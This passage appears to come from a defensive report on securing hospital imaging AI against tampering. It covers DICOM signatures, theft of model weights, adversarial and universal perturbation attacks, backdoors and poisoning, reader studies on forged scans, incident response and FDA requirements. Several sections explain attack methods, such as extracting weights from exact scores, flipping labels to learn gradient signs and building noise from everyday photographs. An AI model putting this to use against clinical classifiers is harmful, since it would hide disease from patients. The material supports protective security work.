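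Three radiologists are a small sample, but the generator dates from 2019, and forgeries from newer ones are probably harder to spot. Better training of the classifier would not help much, because "cancer" is the right answer for an altered scan that shows a convincing tumour. The hospital has to establish whether the scan is genuine. Statistical detectors may not be able to tell either. One method that uses the camera's noise pattern to find forgeries in ordinary photographs did not work on the altered CT scans without adaptation.

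### How a DICOM signature works

A signature lets every later recipient check a file against what the scanner produced, without a separate list of trusted hashes. Levy and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks defeated five medical defences, also recommend signatures. The creator signature is the most useful type here. DICOM (2024) describes it as a lifetime check that nobody has altered the pixels since the file was created.

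1. When the scanner or its workstation creates the file, it gathers the pixels and certain tags. At a minimum these include the identifying numbers of the image, series and study, the creation time if recorded, and details of the equipment.
2. It calculates a hash of this material and encrypts the hash with a private key, which only that device should hold.
3. It stores the result in the file, along with a list of the signed parts and a certificate that names the key's owner and contains the matching public key.
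4. The PACS, viewer or AI server that receives the file recalculates the hash and uses the public key to recover the signed one. If the two match and the certificate belongs to a trusted device, the signed parts are unchanged.

The usual method is RSA. If $h$ is the hash, padded to a standard length, and $s$ the signature, then

$$s=h^{d}\bmod n \qquad\text{and}\qquad s^{e}\bmod n=h$$

where $d$ is the private key, $e$ and $n$ form the public key, and "mod" means the remainder after division. With the toy values $n=33$, $d=7$ and $e=3$, a hash of 4 gives the signature 16, and $16^3 \bmod 33$ gives 4 again. If an attacker edits the image so that its hash becomes 5, the check fails. Forging a new signature requires $d$, which nobody knows how to work out from the public key when $n$ is hundreds of digits long.

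The patient's name and ID are missing from the minimum list of signed tags. An attacker could therefore put a pneumonia patient's name on a healthy person's signed X-ray without invalidating the signature. The standard allows a device to sign additional tags, so the hospital should have it sign the patient's ID. The receiver should also check that the signed study number belongs to an examination the patient had.

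DICOM (2026) defines another signature for when a technician or doctor approves an image. It proves that the pixels are the ones that person saw, which is useful in a later dispute but doesn't protect against changes made before that person looked at the scan.

### What happens after legitimate processing

Any change to the signed pixels breaks the signature, whether it comes from an attacker or from ordinary software that compresses or shrinks the image. Even dividing the same compressed data into different blocks can break it. The AI server should therefore check the signature on the original file before reducing the image to the size the classifier accepts.

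A PACS can handle signatures in two ways. Under the basic rules in DICOM (2026), it guards stored images against tampering and checks signatures "wherever possible". Before sending an image on, it removes any signature that a permitted change of format may have broken, and signs the parts it verified on arrival. The recipient must then trust the PACS as well as the scanner, because someone who controls the PACS could alter the image and sign the altered version. DICOM (2026) also offers bit-preserving storage, in which the PACS forwards every value unchanged, along with the original signature. This is better for a classifier because the AI server can check the scanner's signature directly.

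Service or installation engineers typically set up the creator's key. If they put the same key on every scanner, a thief who copies it from one machine can sign images for all of them. DICOM (2026) leaves each site to decide how to issue and check certificates. It also permits the old hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, although it notes that MD5's inventors advise against using it. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues), a draft revision from March 2026, would drop both from its new signature types and require RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. Hospitals can already use SHA-256 under the current standard.

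### What signatures cannot stop

Encryption and signatures protect different parts of the route. The table applies when both work, the AI server checks the scanner's original signature, and the server refuses unsigned files. If it accepted unsigned files, an attacker could delete the signature.

| Where the attacker makes the change | Does encrypted transfer stop it? | Does the scanner's signature reveal it? |
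|---|---|---|
| In the scene, such as a metal marker or a sticker on the skin | No | No |
| In the scanner or workstation, before signing | No | No |
| On the cable to the PACS | Yes | Yes |
| In the PACS's storage | No | Yes |
| On the AI server, after the check | No | No |

Encryption would have stopped the hidden Raspberry Pi if the workstation and the PACS had also checked each other's certificates. A signature would have revealed changes made on the cable even without encryption, but it would not have kept the images or passwords private.

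The most serious gap in image signing is malware on the workstation, which could alter a scan before the workstation signs it. Signing inside the scanner would help, if the manufacturer offers it. Objects in the scene require other precautions, such as controlling the examination room and having a technician look for things that should not be there. If an outside clinic owns the camera and the key, a signature cannot establish that its photograph is genuine, so signatures offer an insurer little protection against a dishonest clinic.

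### Encryption and signatures in practice

DICOM has supported encrypted connections since 1999 but does not require them. DICOM's *Security* page says it is "quite common" for hospitals to send each other unencrypted files through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts the link between sites, but warns that this may not be advisable. Anyone who gets inside either hospital's network can still read the files.

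The most recent figures come from Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, which examined 3,627 DICOM servers reachable from the internet in November and December 2025. Only about five of them (0.14%) used encryption, and 99.56% accepted connections without checking the name by which a DICOM device identifies itself. A careful hospital would not expose a DICOM server to the internet, so these servers are probably among the worst protected, and the figures are weak evidence about internal networks. The main evidence about internal networks is older. In 2019, a PACS supplier with more than 2,000 installations told Mirsky and colleagues that its hospitals did not encrypt internal traffic because "it is not common practice".

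Evidence on the use of signatures comes mostly from expert statements. Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any PACS use them, although some suppliers offered them. *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging* says that many protections against altered images and similar attacks "are not in common use", and that hospitals may need profiles and test tools before they can deploy keys and signatures. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding hacked DICOM images*, the radiologist Benoît Desjardins says manufacturers have not implemented most of DICOM's security features. He wants every receiver to check creator signatures and warn users when one is missing or invalid.

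A hospital can find out which digital signature types a product supports from its DICOM conformance statement. The template in DICOM (2026) has a section for listing them, which the manufacturer must mark "N/A" if the product supports none. The hospital has to ask about the scanner, the PACS and the AI server separately, because a signature is useless if the next machine deletes or ignores it.

### Guidelines for radiology departments

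The Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) and the American College of Radiology (ACR) published joint guidelines in 2025, and four of the authors presented them at SIIM's 2026 meeting. The white paper, by Chen, Desjardins and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats*, replaces a set of recommendations from 2019. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, it advises departments to:

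- encrypt data and keep backups;
- use firewalls and VPNs, and control physical access in several layers;
- apply manufacturers' recommended security settings and install updates regularly;
- disable unused network ports and allow only approved programs to run;
- train staff and prepare teams to respond to an attack.

For AI and cloud services, Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity guidance* adds encryption, monitoring for adversarial threats, and checks that vendors meet security requirements.

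In *Radiology vs. ransomware*, Keen reports further advice from the 2026 meeting. Desjardins said that contracts should require vendors to report breaches and to let the hospital see their logs on request. He also wants vendors to list the components in each device, so the hospital knows which ones need patching. Another author, Reza Forghani, warned against loading USB drives or patients' image discs straight into hospital systems.

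Much of this guidance is meant to prevent ransomware attacks and record theft, but following it also makes images harder to alter. Allowing only approved programs to run can stop malware on the workstation, and a backup may contain the original version of an altered scan. A locked room might have stopped the Raspberry Pi attack, but disabling unused ports would not have, because the device was attached to a cable already in use.

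### Keeping the model out of reach

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can run PGD on any computer, as often as they like, without the hospital seeing any queries. The model file therefore needs at least as much protection as the images. The vendor or hospital should keep it on one server rather than copying it to workstations, encrypt it in storage, limit who can export it and log every export. The server should also check the file's signature at start-up, in case someone has replaced it.

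Who can steal the model depends on where it runs. Local administrators may be able to copy a model that runs in the hospital. Running it in the vendor's cloud keeps the weights out of the hospital, but a breach at the vendor could affect every customer. *Mitigating Cyber Risk* (Hardner, 2026) reports the white paper's warning that outside cloud and AI services can become a single point of failure. In federated learning, every participating hospital has the weights, so the developer should assume an attacker could have them too.

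An attacker without the weights may still be able to query the model. A daily query limit is a weak defence, because a hospital with 365,000 studies a year sends about 1,000 images a day, and recent attacks typically need fewer queries. An attack usually submits many slightly different versions of one image, which a hospital rarely has reason to do, so the server can compare each image with recent ones and block an account that keeps sending near-copies. The comparison has to use shrunken images or a network's features, because ordinary hashes will not find near-copies. An attacker can respond by spreading the queries over several accounts or weeks.

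Returning a label instead of an exact score gives the attacker less information per query. For example, the linear classifier from the first section gives a sick patient's X-ray a score of 2.0, or a probability of 88.08%. Changing one black pixel with the average weight of 0.01 to white raises the score to 2.01 and the probability to 88.18%. The attacker can calculate the pixel's weight from that difference, and repeating this for all 50,176 pixels reveals the whole model. If the server rounds to whole percentages or returns only "pneumonia", the answers for the two images are identical.

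Hiding the model's scores slows an attacker down but does not stop the attack. The attacker can first alter the X-ray until its score is almost zero. Changing one pixel can then be enough to flip the label, and from the flip the attacker learns whether that pixel's weight is positive or negative. The fast gradient sign method needs only these signs. Practical attacks test many pixels at once to save queries.

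Hiding exact scores has a clinical drawback, because some hospitals use them to order the reading list. A reasonable compromise is to show staff a few bands, such as "urgent" and "routine", and keep exact scores in a restricted log for checking the model's performance.

### Attacks that need no queries

Query limits don't stop an attacker who prepares images on a surrogate model and sends each one only once. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues studied what makes such attacks carry over to the real classifier in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020). They tested classifiers for diabetic eye disease, chest X-rays and breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. They varied the training data, the network design, and whether the real and surrogate models started from random weights or from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of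 everyday photographs.

Pretraining could greatly increase the attack's success, even when the surrogate and the real model had different designs. One likely reason is that both models keep some of what they learned from the same photographs. The attacks transferred better when pretraining improved the classifiers' performance more, so developers who need pretraining most also take on the most risk. Training the surrogate on different data from the real model considerably weakened the attack, and using a different design as well weakened it further.

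Bortsova and colleagues note that previous studies of black-box attacks on medical classifiers, including the one by Finlayson and colleagues, trained the attacker's substitute model and the target classifier on the same data. The drop to 15.1% accuracy on chest X-rays in the Finlayson study therefore applies to an attacker who has the developer's training images. That is realistic for a product built on public data, but probably too pessimistic for one trained on a hospital's private archive.

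Bortsova and colleagues recommend that, in addition to using other defences, developers avoid relying only on standard pretrained networks and public datasets, and keep design details private. They also advise testing with several surrogates that differ from the real model in various ways, because a single surrogate could make the model look much safer or weaker than it is.

### Building an attack from ordinary photographs

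Keeping training images private offers less protection once the weights leak. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, built attacks on ImageNet-pretrained classifiers for skin lesions, retinal scans and pneumonia on chest X-rays without using any medical images. They started with a blank pattern and ran through 100,000 everyday photographs, using the medical classifier's gradients to adjust the pattern so that it changed the classifier's answers. This produced a single noise pattern that an attacker could add to any patient's image.

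At a size of 4% of an average image, the pattern was almost invisible, yet it changed the main network's classification of about 80% of skin images and 50% of chest X-rays. The network missed most of the pneumonia cases because the pattern made it classify most X-rays as normal, when only half of them were. When Minagi and colleagues designed the pattern specifically to produce a "normal" result, the network classified nearly every X-ray as normal.

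Patterns aimed at a chosen diagnosis mostly succeeded more than 90% of the time, about as often as patterns built from the medical training images. But patterns meant to produce "pneumonia" succeeded 60–80% of the time, and about 50% of the X-rays would have received that diagnosis without them. Photographs from a different public collection worked about as well as those from ImageNet, so the attacker did not need the original pretraining images.

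Training from random weights made the photograph-based patterns less effective but did not remove the weakness. Accuracy barely changed on two of the tasks, at 95.3% rather than 95.5% on retinal scans and 97.8% rather than 97.6% on chest X-rays. The method is worth trying on similar tasks, though the result may not hold for smaller datasets or harder diagnoses.

The attack still required the medical classifier's weights to compute gradients, but it used the photographs in place of patients' images. Someone who steals a model file can therefore attack the model without also breaking into an image archive. For some foundation models, the attacker does not even need to steal a file. The universal noise attack on pathology models required only the public foundation model, not the hospital's own classifier.

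Secrecy is still worth having where it is easy to maintain. Private training data and an unpublished design make a good surrogate harder to build, and protecting the weights keeps an attacker from using the strongest attacks. But a vendor should not rely on any of these secrets when reporting the model's robust accuracy. Former employees may disclose them, files can leak, and an attacker can guess the design by trying the few pretrained networks that most developers use. Replacing a stolen classifier also takes far longer than changing a stolen password, because a new model must be trained and validated. The new model may share the old one's weaknesses if it starts from the same public weights.

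## Monitoring the model in use and responding to a suspected attack

Some attacks will get past the controls on data, models and files, and hospitals mostly rely on radiologists to notice them. If an attacker has added faint noise to an X-ray, radiologists can still see the pneumonia. If the attacker has edited the pneumonia out of the image, radiologists can catch the attack only by recognising that the image is fake.

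### Can radiologists recognise an altered image?

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained a classifier on mammograms and built generators that inserted cancers into normal images or removed them from diseased ones. They altered 363 test images that the classifier had labeled correctly. Its label changed for 251 of them (69.1%), including 42 of the 44 from which they had removed a cancer.

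Five breast radiologists judged whether images were real or fake, without having to diagnose. They first judged 436 images, half of them altered. They then studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered copy and the difference between the two, and judged 440 new images.

| Radiologist's experience | Altered images recognised, before → after training | Real images recognised, before → after training |
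|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Training clearly helped only the radiologist with 12 years' experience. The one with 13 years caught more fakes afterwards but also doubted half of the real images, and so had mostly become more suspicious. Even the best of the five mistook 6% of real images for fakes before training. At that rate, a hospital with 365,000 studies a year would have about 22,000 false alarms. The radiologists also knew to look for fakes. Those in the CT-GAN trial had no such warning and misdiagnosed nearly every altered scan.

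Synthetic images from newer generators are no easier to detect. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them entirely synthetic. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of images from one set without knowing the purpose of the study. Only seven of the 17 noticed that some were synthetic, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Once they knew, they distinguished real from synthetic images correctly 75% of the time on average, and more experienced radiologists did no better.

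Fake X-rays are harder to detect when an attacker alters a real X-ray than when they generate one from a text description. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with two publicly available commercial image generators. Four radiologists recognised as fake 56.1% of the diseased X-rays generated from text, but only 34.0% of those made by adding disease to a real normal X-ray. They also wrongly suspected 7.6% of real X-rays. When shown each fake they had missed beside a real X-ray and told that one of the two was synthetic, the radiologists picked the right one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They could therefore often see the flaws once they had a reason to look and a real image for comparison.

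The closest recent evidence on forgeries that hide disease is a quality check in *MieDB-100k* (2026), a dataset for medical image editing. Three medical experts compared 100 real healthy images with images in which a generator had filled in healthy tissue. They judged the generated image less realistic in only 8–15% of pairs, and mostly rated the two equal. A hospital should not count on its radiologists to spot a well-made forgery.

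### When a wrong answer sways the doctor

Radiologists are a better safeguard against attacks that fool only the classifier, as long as they do not simply accept its answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

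Other experiments found smaller effects, especially among experienced doctors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers with false AI findings on brain scans. The share of these scans called unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers.

An attacker trying to hide a cancer would want the opposite error, false reassurance. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast cases. Junior trainees chose the right next step for 48% of the cancers when the AI risk estimate was misleading, compared with 92% when it was right. Senior trainees did no worse with misleading estimates. The test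 was small and used no images, so it is better evidence of who is most at risk of being misled than of how many cancers an attack would hide.

None of this means that doctors should ignore the classifier. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 4.8 when it was wrong. By those figures, the feedback helps on balance if it is right more than about 26% of the time:

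$$\frac{4.8}{13.4+4.8}\approx 0.26$$

But the attacker chooses the patients for whom it is wrong, and those patients bear the whole loss.

Warning clinicians about a suspect classifier may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A stronger precaution is for the radiologist to record a finding before the software shows the classifier's answer. This takes longer, but it also gives the hospital a record of disagreements to monitor.

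### When the classifier decides what people read

That precaution fails if the classifier's output determines which images a person sees. Suppose an attacker makes the classifier label the X-rays of 100 patients with pneumonia "normal". A radiologist who reads every X-ray independently might find 90 of the cases. If the wrong label sways the radiologist, the number might fall to 60. If the software files "normal" X-rays without anyone reading them, the radiologist will find none of the cases.

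*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes between using AI to advise a radiologist, to sort examinations by risk, and to replace one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. If two radiologists each miss 20% of cancers independently, together they miss 4%. If a fooled classifier replaces one of them, the risk of a missed cancer rises to 20%. The paper warns that when AI sorts examinations, a reading list with an unusually high share of cancers may unconsciously change a radiologist's threshold for suspicion. A low-risk list could have the opposite effect, and an attacker would send a patient with cancer to that list.

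A hospital that uses a filter should therefore have radiologists read a large random sample of the images the filter removes. If they read only 5%, the chance that they see none of $n$ attacked images is $0.95^n$, so an attacker could hide 59 patients before the hospital had a 95% chance of seeing even one.

### Comparing models with MEDLEY

A hospital can also use software to watch for disagreement, by running an older version of its classifier or one from another vendor in the background and reviewing cases where the answers differ. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) proposes a general system of this kind. MEDLEY runs models in parallel and shows the doctor each answer, including minority answers, with a note on the model's origin and limits, whereas an ordinary ensemble combines the answers into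 one.

Abtahi and colleagues (2026) adapted MEDLEY to detect poisoning attacks. For the pneumonia classifier, this would mean comparing the current version with the previous two and with other vendors' models. The hospital first measures how often the models disagree in normal use, then looks for changes from that baseline. Abtahi and colleagues expect poisoning to cause disagreements that concentrate in one patient group, start suddenly rather than gradually, or cluster around one diagnostic decision.

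They also suggest how to interpret disagreements between models. If models of different designs agree with one another but differ from the older versions, medical practice or the patient population has probably changed. If one vendor's model differs from all the rest, that model may have been attacked. But a model might also differ from the rest because it copes badly with a new scanner, which weakens the second inference.

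MEDLEY has not been tested for this purpose. The 2025 demonstration used more than 30 language models on 12 invented written cases, with no images, and its designers call it "not yet a validated clinical tool". The 2026 paper labels every configuration for detecting poisoning "unvalidated" and says that nobody has assessed the computing requirements or clinical feasibility.

A hospital can easily compare its current classifier with the previous version. Suppose it takes 1,400 chest X-rays a week, and the two versions disagree on 4%, or 56. A backdoor in the current version that hides pneumonia in five patients a week would raise this to 61, well within normal variation. The hospital should instead count only X-rays that the previous version calls pneumonia and the current one calls normal. If there are usually two a week, the attack would raise the count to seven, provided that the previous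 version catches all five cases. Chance alone would produce a count that high only about once in four years.

### Why several models can fail together

Comparing models' outputs works only if the models have different weaknesses. If three models each miss 10% of pneumonias and their errors are independent, all three miss the same case only 0.1% of the time. But if all three were built from the same backdoored pretrained model, the trigger can make them all give the same wrong answer, so the comparison raises no alarm.

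Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different designs, training methods and data are unlikely to share a weakness, but it is hard to be sure that two models differ in these ways. In their own supply-chain scenario, 50 to 200 institutions inherit a backdoor from one foundation model. Two vendors may have started from the same public weights or trained on the same poisoned public images. Bortsova and colleagues found that shared pretraining also helps evasion attacks transfer between models.

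A hospital should ask each vendor which pretrained model and datasets it used. Comparing the current model with an older version helps only if the older one predates the poisoning, so the hospital should keep a version from before its own images entered the training set. Comparing models cannot reveal a swapped or convincingly forged image.

### Telling an attack from ordinary change

Most rises in error have innocent causes. To investigate one, the hospital needs the classifier's error rates broken down by site, scanner, date, software version and patient group. The patterns below can suggest a cause but can't prove it, because a careful attacker can imitate an innocent one.

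| Possible cause | When errors rise | Where and in whom | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner or settings | On the day of the change | Most kinds of patient on that machine | Compare similar patients on the old and new machines |
| Changed patient mix | Gradually, or when a new clinic opens | Overall, but not within each patient group | Recalculate the rate for each group |
| Ordinary error | No clear start | Mostly borderline images, at every site | Ask a second radiologist; expect disagreement there too |
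| Backdoor | After a model update, or when someone first uses the trigger | Clearly diseased patients whose images share a feature | Remove the feature and classify the image again |
| Altered or swapped files | At any time | Patients linked by one account or part of the network | Compare each file with the scanner's signature or hash |

A change in the patient mix can cause an alarming drop in a classifier's overall detection rate. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of severe pneumonias and 80% of mild ones. If half the cases are severe, it detects 87.5% overall. If a new outpatient clinic cuts the severe share to 20%, the overall rate falls to 83%, although the classifier detects severe and mild cases as well as before.

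To find out whether the model has changed, the hospital can keep a few hundred images with known diagnoses and the exact scores that the approved model gave them. If the same images now get different scores, someone has changed the model or the software around it. If the scores match, the cause probably lies in the new images. The scores would also match if the model had a backdoor from the start.

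When several missed cases share a mark, an investigator can test whether the mark caused the errors. If it is a trigger, covering it with pixels copied from nearby tissue should restore the right diagnosis, and pasting it onto other patients' X-rays should change their diagnoses to the same wrong answer. As a control, the investigator can cover an equally large area elsewhere in the image. These tests work for a visible patch but not for a faint pattern spread over the whole image, which requires the original image from the scanner.

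The hardest case is a backdoor aimed at a patient group, because the model's worse performance for that group can look like ordinary inequality in care. If the gap disappears when the developer retrains the model without a suspect batch of data, that batch caused it. The developer can then check the provenance records for evidence that someone poisoned the batch on purpose.

### How many cases reveal a rise in missed disease

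Error rates based on few patients jump around, so the hospital has to decide how large a rise it can hope to notice. Let $p_0$ be the usual share of missed cases and $p_1$ the higher share. The number of confirmed cases needed is roughly

$$n=\left(\frac{2.33\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

The constants give a 1% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. Suppose the classifier normally misses 10% of pneumonias, and the hospital confirms 2,000 cases a year.

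| Change in missed cases | Confirmed cases needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | About 107 | 3 weeks |
| 10% to 15% | About 400 | 10 weeks |
| 10% to 10.9% | About 11,400 | Almost 6 years |

The last row shows the effect a backdoor would have if it always worked and the trigger appeared on one pneumonia patient in 100. Error rates can reveal a widespread failure, but they are nearly useless for detecting an attacker who picks a few victims. To detect that kind of attack, the hospital has to review the missed cases, particularly any with obvious disease.

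Breaking the figures down by patient group makes each count smaller. If a group accounts for 5% of pneumonia cases, the hospital needs four years to collect 400 cases from that group. Checking many groups also produces more false alarms. Testing 20 groups once a month at the 1% level would produce two or three a year. The hospital should therefore examine the images more closely after an unexpected result before announcing an attack.

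All these counts depend on knowing who had pneumonia. If the hospital takes the diagnosis from the radiologist's report, and the classifier swayed the radiologist, the missed case is never counted. Later scans, laboratory tests and discharge diagnoses are better evidence but take longer to arrive.

### Responding to a suspected attack

The hospital should start its response before it is certain of the cause, because waiting for proof leaves patients exposed. The radiology department, the security staff and the vendor need to agree on the steps in advance:

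1. **Preserve images and logs.** Save the scanner's originals, the PACS copies, the reduced images that reached the classifier, its scores, the model file and the access records. Stop automatic deletion and retraining, and investigate copies rather than the saved files. If patients are in immediate danger, take the classifier out of use at the same moment, but do not wipe its server.
2. **Read without the model.** Hide its results, cancel its priority scores and return every filtered image to the reading list, in order of clinical urgency. If the filter had been removing 80 X-rays a day and each takes three minutes to read, radiologists need four extra hours a day. A hospital that has never practised this may find that it lacks the staff.
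3. **Restore a trusted version.** Choose one from before the suspected tampering, check its signature, and test it on both the stored images and the suspicious ones. Install it on a clean server, since the attacker may still control the old one. If the backdoor came with the original pretrained model, no earlier version is safe, and the hospital has to continue without a classifier or use an unrelated one.
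4. **Recheck affected patients.** Go back to the last date on which there is good evidence that the system was sound. With detection delays that may reach 6 to 12 months, this can cover a great many people.
5. **Notify the manufacturer and the authorities.** Do this as soon as there is a credible suspicion, without waiting for the recheck to finish, because other hospitals may be using the same model.
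6. **Vet the data before retraining.** Set aside everything collected during the suspect period until the developer has checked its origin, labels and features.

Radiologists should recheck the X-rays in order of priority. The hospital that takes 1,400 chest X-rays a week would have about 36,500 from six months, and the trusted version can reclassify them all quickly. If it finds seven a week that it classifies as pneumonia and the suspect version classified as normal, radiologists have about 180 to read first. They should then read X-rays that contain the suspected trigger and those that nobody read the first time. The radiologists should not see the earlier result, and they need the original images from the scanner if someone may have altered the PACS. The trusted version also misses some cases, so a patient may have pneumonia even if both versions classify the X-ray as normal.

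The manufacturer can warn other customers and compare their results, which may reveal a pattern too faint to see in one hospital. The European Union's AI Act includes procedures for reporting serious incidents, as Farhad Abtahi notes in Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026). The report to the authorities should separate what the hospital has observed, such as 12 missed pneumonias with the same mark, from its guess about who was responsible.

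Retraining too early could put the backdoor into the new model if the labels come from radiologists' reports, as in the earlier pneumonia example. If the backdoor led the classifier to label an X-ray showing disease as normal and the radiologist agreed, that X-ray would enter the next training set with the trigger and the attacker's chosen label, without any further work by the attacker. The developer should replace those labels with the corrected diagnoses from the recheck before training again.

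## Meeting regulators' and buyers' requirements

Only the manufacturer can do many of the checks described so far, because it has the training images, the model's weights and the staff to attack the model. Regulators can require some of that work, and a hospital can ask for more before it signs a contract. As of December 2026, medical device rules in the United States and the European Union require manufacturers to manage security risks, but do not specifically require them to attack a diagnostic classifier and report the results.

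### What is binding in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices in the United States. Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security requirements for "cyber devices", which are devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker might exploit. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) treats even a USB port as a way to connect, so nearly every diagnostic classifier qualifies.

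A manufacturer that applies to sell such a device must:

- submit a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing security weaknesses after the sale;
- maintain processes that give a reasonable assurance of security, and release patches, as soon as possible for the most dangerous weaknesses;
- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components.

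The FDA can refuse to authorise a device on security grounds. It gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly discovered threat. But the security requirements apply only to new applications, so a classifier authorised before March 2023 may never have had to meet them if its manufacturer has not needed to apply again.

Most of the rest of the guidance, issued on 3 February 2026, is advice, and the FDA explains that "should" means recommended but not required. The FDA mentions AI once in the document, to say that the general security objectives apply to devices that contain AI, and does not mention data poisoning or evasion.

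Some of the FDA's advice helps against both adversarial and backdoor attacks. The agency recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter data on it, as someone might with a hidden Raspberry Pi like Mirsky and colleagues'. It also wants devices to verify that incoming data has not changed in transit or storage, which they could do if scanners signed their images. The threat model should cover the supply chain, which for a classifier ought to include any downloaded pretrained model.

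The recommended security tests are less useful here. They include fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed or unexpected data, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. An X-ray altered with PGD is a valid file, so the software processes it normally even though the model misclassifies it. These tests would miss the problem unless the penetration testers chose to attack the model itself.

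The software bill of materials has a similar gap. The FDA defines it as an inventory of software components and their dependencies, and does not mention model weights or training images. A vendor could list every code library in its product and leave out the public model the classifier was built from.

The FDA's advice on modifications matters most for poisoning. The FDA lists algorithm changes that leave the architecture, software structure and connectivity alone among the changes unlikely to affect security. Retraining seems to fit this description because it changes only the network's weights. If a retrained model needs a new application, the manufacturer could then submit a shorter security file, even though retraining is when poisoned images would affect the model. However, the FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the change, and a reviewer might not accept that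 retraining belongs in this category.

### The draft guidance on AI devices

In January 2025, the FDA published a separate draft document on AI-enabled device software that covers poisoning and evasion. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations*, the FDA asks makers of cyber devices to address data poisoning, model evasion, model theft, data leakage, overfitting, bias and declining performance. The FDA describes data poisoning as the deliberate injection of inauthentic or maliciously modified data, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*.

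The FDA had still not finalised the draft in early October 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months. Even the final version will be a recommendation, because FDA guidance does not create legal duties by itself.

Other parts of the draft would help a reviewer judge how exposed a classifier is to attack. The FDA asks manufacturers that used a pretrained model to name the dataset it was trained on and explain how they obtained it. Manufacturers should also describe any checks on the quality of incoming images, report performance for separate patient groups, and explain any difference between the version they tested and the one they will sell. For clinical validation, the draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate.

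The model description should be detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent model. An attacker could use it to build a good surrogate, so this part of the file should stay confidential. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the draft includes formats for model cards, which are short summaries of a model for the public.

FDA reviewers may already be asking about these attacks. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in security questions specific to AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. This is the law firm's impression from advising manufacturers, and it gives no counts. The firm also points to AAMI CR515:2025, an FDA-recognised report from a medical device standards body, which describes 15 types of threat to devices that use machine learning, including poisoning, evasion and compromised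 software libraries. A manufacturer can use the report as a checklist for a threat model.

### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

A classifier that learns from new images every year might need another application for each new version. To avoid this, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing submission (Fox, *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*).

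King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* dates the final guidance on these plans to 4 December 2024, while National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) gives 18 August 2025, when the FDA issued the current version.

A plan protects patients from poisoning only if its tests can detect the poisoning. Suppose the pneumonia vendor's plan accepts a retrained model when its AUROC on clean images falls by no more than 0.01. In the experiment by Nwadike and colleagues, the best AUROCs of the models with and without a backdoor differed by 0.005, so the backdoored model could have passed this test. The vendor would then send it to every customer without another FDA review.

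The plan should therefore set conditions on the data as well as the score. For example, it could require the vendor to scan each hospital's new images separately, hold them for three months, and compare the new model with the previous one on clearly diseased patients. It should also say who can stop a release and which earlier version the vendor will restore if something goes wrong.

### The European AI Act

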